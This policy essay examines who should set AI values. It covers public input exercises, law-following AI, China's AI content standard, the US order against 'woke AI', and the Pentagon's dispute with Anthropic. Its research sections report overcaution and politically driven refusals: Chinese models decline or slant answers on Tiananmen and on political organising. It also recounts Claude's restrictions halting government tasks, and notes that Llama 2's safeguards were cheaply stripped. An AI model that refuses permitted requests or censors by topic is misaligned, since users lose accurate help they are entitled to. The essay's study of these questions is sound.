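Developers have tried weaker versions of public authorship. In the 2023 Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The public's constitution left out statements that divided the two main groups of voters, such as those on whether to put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Leaving them out made the result easier to accept but left the most contested questions unanswered.

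In August 2025, OpenAI reported the results of a similar exercise. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and looked for changes that would bring the two closer. It adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging how much power the public gets in such exercises. They take the example of rules about how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

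- **Level 0.** The company writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1.** The public makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them.
- **Level 2.** The public writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a process fixed in advance.
- **Level 3.** The public's rules bind the company, which can't veto them.
- **Level 4.** A binding process starts automatically in set circumstances, for example before the release of a more persuasive model.
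- **Level 5.** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes.

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's experiment at about level 1. The company removed duplicates and reworded some of the public's principles before training a research model on them, and it later used one clause to train a model that it released. The experiment would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results. By the same standard, OpenAI's exercise was at level 1, because OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

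Companies can choose to go further. Meta's Oversight Board operates at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has bound itself to follow those rulings. But the board's advice on Meta's general policies is only at level 1, and the board was not designed to be representative of the public.

Level 1, which developers already reach voluntarily, would satisfy a statute that required only "public input". Requiring level 2 would change more, because the company could use its veto only openly and on grounds it had announced earlier, and a regulator could check whether it had complied. Making the public's rules binding is riskier, because a poorly informed panel could commit a company to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want evidence that a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate before it receives more power.

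### The danger of ceremony

The best argument for procedural rules is that they allow for disagreement about values. A legislature can require a developer to publish a policy on how its chatbot discusses immigration, explain it and answer objections, without deciding what the policy should be. People who want more immigration and people who want less can both support such a law, and a future majority can use the same procedure to change the policy.

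The danger is that a company can follow the procedure without giving up any power. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a late-night council hearing in Texas. When a speaker asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in, the mayor told her she was already doing so. She asked, "With any power?" and the few people in the room applauded.

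The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a more serious form of this problem in American workplaces. After Congress banned job discrimination, employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these measures as evidence of compliance, even where they had changed little. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law was meant to control ended up shaping what it required.

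AI developers could write specs, set up ethics boards and hold consultations just for show. An agency that checked only whether a company had held a consultation would encourage it to put as little effort as possible into holding one. Abiri, who cites Edelman, recommends impartial review and a public register of appeals that lists any changes they led to. If 5,000 people had appealed against a chatbot's refusals and the developer had never changed a rule, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the appeals process was for show.

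### Three fair votes, three different rules

Even a sincere procedure isn't neutral, because its design affects the result. Suppose a panel of 100 citizens has to decide what a chatbot should do when a user asks whether the country should admit more immigrants. It could decline to take a side, present several views, or give an opinion. The members rank the options as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
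|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Decline | Several views | Opinion |
| 35 | Opinion | Several views | Decline |
| 25 | Several views | Opinion | Decline |

If everyone votes once for their favourite, declining wins with 40 votes. If the two most popular options go to a second round, the 25 members whose favourite has dropped out switch to giving an opinion, which wins by 60 to 40. If the panel instead compares the options in pairs, presenting several views beats declining by 60 to 40 and giving an opinion by 65 to 35. The same people with the same preferences would choose three different rules depending on the voting method, and real democracies or associations use each method.

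Whoever picks the voting method therefore has some power over the outcome. So does whoever chooses the options, the panel's members or the experts who brief them. A panel of users, for instance, would exclude people who refuse to use chatbots.

AI may also influence the preferences that a procedure collects. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI systems can shape people so deeply that it becomes hard to tell which preferences are really their own. If a popular chatbot told users for five years that good assistants never discuss politics, a panel might sincerely agree and vote for the rule the developer had originally chosen.

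These are serious objections to any claim that a procedure simply reveals what the public wants. They don't show that a public procedure is worse than a private one, because a company that writes its own spec also picks the options, the raters and the experts. A legislature can reduce the problem by fixing the voting method before anyone knows which option it favours, and by repeating the process every few years with new members.

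### Models that obey the law

Substantive rules avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance which values are required or prohibited. For behaviour that hardly anyone defends, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, a ban is simpler than a citizens' panel. Bans are harder to enforce against models that anyone can download and modify. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, users soon circulated a version without its safety features. According to *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, the research group Palisade found that removing such safeguards from even the largest model cost about $200.

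A broader option is to require AI systems to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on such agents and require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. An agent would still work loyally for its user, but only within the law. Its duties would include core parts of criminal and constitutional law.

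*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the need for law-abiding agents is greatest in government. A human official who receives an illegal order can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI agents that follow any instruction replaced most officials, a leader could act illegally without persuading anyone to help. Suing afterwards often fails because immunity rules protect governments and their staff from many claims. The paper therefore proposes that governments verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power. A statute could require this through procurement rules that forbid agencies to use an agent that hasn't passed the required tests.

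The proposal is modelled on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes agents must obey the law themselves. An employer can't make a theft lawful by ordering a clerk to commit it. An AI agent has no such duty today, since only people and organisations can break the law.

Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code, which worked badly for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that today's models can read statutes and cases as written. But in the tests of AI agents' compliance with EU law described earlier, even agents that had the text and worked examples often broke the rules.

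Requiring AI to obey the law is a substantive rule, but public procedures determine its content. Legislatures pass the laws, courts interpret them, and when a law changes, the model's duties change with it. This gives the proposal a better claim to legitimacy than a company's list of principles. Kolt and colleagues, who support the wider project of designing AI around law, call it a "lower bound" because law leaves most moral questions open. In most countries, for example, a chatbot can argue for or against immigration without breaking any law.

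Someone also has to decide which country's law applies. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States. If a German user asks an American company's model to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust for American readers, the model could follow the law of the user's country, the company's, the readers' or the servers'. Kolt and colleagues list similar options and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

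Strict obedience to the law can be harmful too. People sometimes break a traffic law to get a dying passenger to hospital, and legislators usually write laws assuming that enforcement will be incomplete. California sensibly requires manufacturers of driverless cars to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except where departing from it makes people safer. It would be much harder to write an equally clear exception for a general assistant, because people agree more about what makes a road safer than about what justifies breaking the law.

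Unjust laws are the most serious problem. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system clearly shouldn't carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights as a fallback. But a model that decides which laws are too unjust to follow is no longer simply obeying the law, and whoever designs its exceptions is making a political choice. Some of those choices would be easy, but reasonable people would disagree about others, such as whether a model should help collect a tax that falls mainly on a powerless minority.

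### What a list of rights protects, and what it freezes

A rights catalogue would put that fallback into every model from the start. It would protect minorities in a way that procedures can't guarantee. A properly selected panel in a conservative country might follow Abiri's principles perfectly and still vote that chatbots should tell gay teenagers they are sick. A requirement that models respect people's equal dignity would exclude that answer before anyone voted.

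Rights give less guidance when they conflict, or when they don't apply, as with how many work visas to issue. A right to free expression supports letting a model write a cruel joke about a religion, while a right to equal treatment may count against it, and the catalogue of rights doesn't rank the two. The Knight Institute argues that democracies should examine the policy an AI system embeds, including how it distributes resources and respect, rather than mainly whether it violates rights.

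A substantive rule can also lock in an answer while the public is still debating the question. In 1996, Congress defined marriage in federal law as the union of one man and one woman. About a quarter of Americans then supported same-sex marriage, compared with roughly two thirds today. Suppose chatbots had been many people's main source of information in 1996, and Congress had required them to present its definition as correct. Supporters of same-sex marriage would have had to contradict that source to make their case, and opinion might have changed more slowly.

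Legislatures can repeal such rules, and courts can strike them down, as the Supreme Court did with the main part of the marriage law in 2013. But the people who won that case had first persuaded others that the law was wrong. Some earlier civil rights campaigners openly broke laws for the same purpose. A rule in a model leaves less room for persuasion and disobedience, because every copy applies it in every conversation. Kolt and colleagues similarly treat people's ability to resist law as one of law's strengths.

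The argument for writing specific values into law is therefore strongest for a short list of protections that a society has already settled and that a majority might be tempted to remove. For contested questions, it is better for law to set a procedure, provided the public can change the result and the developer can't quietly ignore it. For example, a legislature could require a model never to demean people for their sexuality, and leave a citizens' panel to decide whether the model should give an opinion on immigration. People would disagree about where the boundary between the two lies. Some citizens would say that certain arguments against immigration demean immigrants, and a court or legislature would have to decide whether the panel could still consider those arguments.

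## What are the dangers when a state prescribes AI values?

China prescribes values for every chatbot that companies offer to the public there, and a company that fails the government's test can't lawfully launch its service. The US government prescribes values only for the models that its own agencies buy, so a company that fails loses a very large customer but can still sell to others. Both governments have gone beyond settled protections and prescribed values on questions that divide their citizens.

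### How China turns socialist values into a pass rate

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of twelve includes democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Individually, the twelve are about as hard to object to as the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Measures are more specific about what a model may not produce, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal tools. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

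A technical standard tells companies how to measure compliance. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China list 31 risks. They range from inciting subversion to discrimination and invasions of privacy. The main numbers are:

- **Training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source.
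- **Output.** At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
- **Test materials.** The company needs at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords, according to the vendor Tech Jack Solutions.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite banned content, and answer all others. A technical document from February 2024, on which the standard builds, put figures on this. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of one set of questions and at most 5 per cent of another.

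The data rule can exclude much more than banned content. If 600 of a foreign news site's 10,000 articles contain something on the list, that is 6 per cent, so the company cannot use the other 9,400 either.

The output rule gives companies a reason to make their chatbots refuse questions, because a refusal contains none of the listed risks. Companies also have a duty to answer everything else, but they probably have more to fear from one notorious answer about the Communist Party than from a hundred needless refusals. They must also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but a chatbot that always reflects mainstream opinion is not much use to someone trying to change it.

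China treats all this as safety regulation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and regulators use the methods of product safety law to enforce a political line.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports the registration of services, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, questions how closely Chinese companies will follow such rules while rushing to release new models.

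### What Chinese models refuse to do

In a 2026 study, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent.

A high refusal rate can reflect either censorship or excessive caution about anything sensitive. To separate the two explanations, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including American and Chinese ones, by changing one feature of a request at a time. In one experiment, requests for help with a political activity differed only in whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. A model that was merely overcautious would treat all three alike. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China.

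Another experiment varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models similarly refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the event was peaceful and pro-government.

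The models were also cruder than the human censors. They could distinguish criticism from organising, but they still refused some criticism that couldn't have led people to organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that different incentives explain this. A government has a reason to tolerate some complaints because it learns about corrupt officials and local grievances from them, whereas a developer gains little from tolerating complaints and risks punishment if it misjudges one.

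Users can get different answers in different languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or slanted their answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive prompts accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. In Chinese it refused the prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Chinese models in the study refused even the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", which looks like a ban on the subject. Microsoft's Phi-4 seemed to show ordinary caution, since its refusals depended on how provocative a prompt was.

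A regulator that only counts refusals can also mistake censorship for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with covert propaganda, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. As a check, it also includes 50 factual claims that are critical of China. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like any other political topic, with compliance falling by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with these claims (83 per cent) than with harmless ones (70 per cent). But for two Chinese labs, the check showed that part of their models' apparent caution was political censorship.

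China's rules are the most likely explanation for the refusals, but these studies don't prove it. Chinese models also learn from different text, including state media, and Liu and colleagues say their method can't separate the causes. Still, a lack of knowledge can't explain why GLM-Z1 refuses to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, because it discusses the subject accurately in English.

### What Washington asks of the models it buys

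In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, and its main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It also says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

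That December, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also get enough information from the vendor to judge compliance, such as its usage policy and a summary of how it built the model. Staff must have a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo sets no pass rate. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

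Later clauses covered what a model or its maker may refuse to do. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March, the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed similar terms.

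| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| **What the government prescribes** | Core socialist values and a list of banned content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| **How officials check** | Question banks with minimum pass rates | Contract terms, vendors' documents and reports from staff |
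| **What a company risks** | Its right to offer the service | The contract, and the cost of shutting the system down |
| **What it may offer everyone else** | Only services that follow the same rules | Any lawful model |

An American developer can therefore sell an agency a chatbot that stays neutral on immigration and offer the public one that argues for open borders. But a very large buyer's terms, like a large state's rules, could shape the version everyone else uses. There is no good evidence yet that the order has changed how a public model answers.

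### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted lawful use soon led to a lawsuit. The Pentagon was already using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with those terms in place. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, and the company gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't been written with AI in mind.

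On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

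Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a 2018 law on supply chain security allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

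#### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept giving it work and acted only after the refusal.

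Lin also pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. The Pentagon said in its own memo that the risk had risen because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it, because he made both in the same statement. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. Lin has the stronger argument on that point.

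#### Claude's constitution as evidence

The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. But the Pentagon also said it feared the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit its own moral views.

The D.C. Circuit took this seriously. It described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, and said that restrictions in the model had stopped tasks for government users more than once. One case involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign of malice in that incident, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

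Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the reasoning could apply to any of them. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling also gives developers a reason not to disclose their models' values, since a published spec can be used as evidence against the developer that wrote it.

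The 2018 law defines the risk as someone sabotaging a product or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" it to deny or disrupt its use. Those words don't easily cover refusals that a company openly announces. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

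On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one judgment favours Anthropic and another keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

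### What the US Constitution allows

Congress couldn't simply copy the Chinese Measures. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools may not make children salute the flag, because no official can "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". This rule against compelled speech protects businesses too. In 2023 the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

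Whether the rule protects a chatbot's answers depends on whether those answers are anyone's speech. Comparing a spec to a social network's moderation choices, which *Moody v. NetChoice* protects, helps developers. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in that case warned that the protection might not apply if a company handed moderation decisions to an AI, because it would be unclear whether any human had made an expressive choice. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether model output is protected, and Judge Conway left the question open in the Garcia case.

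Users may have rights even if the developer has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign governments that sent the material. An American who wants to use an opinionated or Chinese-made chatbot could make the same argument.

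The government has much more freedom when it speaks for itself. If the immigration service puts a chatbot on its website, the answers are arguably the government's own speech, and the government may choose their viewpoint. It can also specify what it wants to buy, but it may not use its money to control what a company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV, because the rule governed the charities' own views outside the funded work. The order on woke AI therefore has a strong legal basis when an agency asks for a neutral chatbot for its staff. It would have a much weaker one if an agency rejected a suitable product because it disliked the answers the developer's public chatbot gives.

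### Does prescription protect the biggest companies?

A large company can spread the cost of question banks, trained annotators and lawyers over millions of customers, which a new company can't do. Large companies can also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek are listed among the organisations that drafted the Chinese standard.

The evidence that this has shut out competitors is weak. China had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and its AI industry is highly competitive. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. The rules may have kept out smaller companies that nobody has counted, but they haven't produced a monopoly.

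In the United States, political favour has so far moved business between large companies. After the action against Anthropic, one of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A start-up in the same position might not have survived long enough for a court to rule.

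### Dissent that leaves no trace

The evidence is strongest for the suppression of dissent, at least in China. When a model refuses to help with a leaflet, a translation or a list of volunteers, the refusal hinders political activity before anything is published, whereas social media censors have to wait for a post to appear.

Refusals are also hard to detect. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, but as Liu and colleagues point out, only the user who made the request sees a refusal, and even that user may miss a slanted answer. Nobody outside the companies knows how often ordinary Chinese users get refusals or slanted answers, because researchers have tested the models with their own prompts.

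The American evidence concerns people and companies, not model outputs. In a brief that Lin cited, 38 people who work on AI wrote that the government's actions against Anthropic chilled professional debate about the technology's risks. They had a motive for saying so, but their fear is reasonable after a company has lost a customer as large as the federal government.

### Pressure without a rule

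A government that prescribes AI values by statute has to publish the statute, but officials can get similar results with a phone call or a threat, which leaves nothing for a court or the public to examine. The Supreme Court considered this kind of informal pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech.

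Hegseth's ultimatum is the best-documented American example involving AI. He made the threat in a meeting, and the president announced the ban on social media days before the Pentagon completed the formal finding. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no speech. The public knows about the meeting only because Anthropic refused and then sued. A company that gave in would have had no reason to tell anyone, so the known cases probably understate the problem.

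According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, any American company risks punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

### Neutrality that changes with the president

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Six months later he signed his own order, which called for neutrality and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. Executive orders don't need a vote in Congress, so the next president could keep the call for neutrality and name climate denial as the dogma instead.

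These policy swings are documented, but we can still only guess at their effect on models. A developer might retrain its model for each administration, keep a separate version for the government, or write its spec so vaguely that it suits everyone. A vague spec would be the cheapest option and would leave the public knowing the least.

Voters who replace a government rightly expect its policies to change. But a model that gave a different account of racial discrimination after every inauguration would be a poor source of information for voters judging that government.

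### Values that travel with the model

A Chinese censor can order a Chinese website to delete a page, but has no power over a website in Kenya. Open models can carry censorship across that border. A filter on a company's own servers doesn't affect copies of the model that people download, but refusals trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are part of every copy. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models refused more often when a request concerned China, which suggests that some restrictions do spread this way.

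The effect abroad is less clear. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found much less censorship in English than in Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking user in Malaysia may encounter more of it than an English-speaking neighbour. *InfoOps Bench* traced some of the blocking to the provider's service rather than the model. Developers elsewhere can also retrain an open model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original refused. Most people who download a model won't retrain it, and they may not know that it censors answers.

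American models are also used abroad, and more people use them through the companies' own services, where nobody else can retrain them. If a developer changed its main model to satisfy the order on woke AI, users in Brazil and India would get an American president's idea of neutrality, even though they can't vote in American elections.

### Private control concentrates power too

If no government may prescribe a model's values, the developer sets them alone. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a version of the legitimacy argument when it wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars its customers may fight, and *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agrees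 with the government that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks private control is harmless, but it doesn't justify what the government did to Anthropic. The Pentagon could have bought another company's model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Congress hadn't decided how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous killing. One official made that decision in a contract clause, and although an elected president had appointed him, the public had only a small part in it.

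### Which prescriptions are harmless?

Some prescriptions, such as the EU's ban on AI that produces child abuse material, are uncontroversial. The Chinese standard also covers discrimination and privacy, as do the laws of most democracies. The danger is that a government can put political bans on the same list and present them all as safety rules.

Kazeev and Phan separate the worst laws, which make a model assert falsehoods, from those that only make it leave things out, as when European law requires search engines to remove certain links about a person. A developer can honestly follow a law that requires omissions by reading it narrowly and telling users that it has affected the answer. If a law requires false statements, the developer can't follow it honestly and must obey or leave the market, unless the law lets the model stay silent.

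The distinction is useful but incomplete, because a government can do great harm through omissions alone. For example, a model might never mention Tiananmen without stating anything false about it. Telling users that the law prevents an answer helps, because they then at least know there is something to look up. But this only works if the law lets the developer tell them, and a government with something to hide has good reason to forbid it. When the law forbids this, Kazeev and Phan suggest a general public notice about the kinds of legal restriction that apply in each country.

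### Can institutions limit the abuse?

An independent body could set the rules instead of ministers. Such a body needs protection from the people who appoint it, and Germany's experience with public broadcasting shows that a court can provide some. In 2009, politicians on the board that runs the broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its chief editor. In 2014, the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and officials may fill no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. A similar limit could apply to any body that writes rules for AI models.

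A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless the legislature renews it, which gives opponents a regular chance to end it. Congress let one post-2001 surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, expire in March 2020, but it has repeatedly renewed another, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, despite long-running complaints about abuse. Sunset clauses would suit rules about contested values better than bans on child abuse material, which should not lapse by accident.

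Courts are the safeguard with the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and gave her final ruling after six months. A Chinese developer has no comparable protection, since Chinese courts can't strike down unconstitutional laws. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's other order while the case continued, saying that judges shouldn't manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Governments are most likely to claim emergency powers over AI in wartime, when judges are least willing to stop them.
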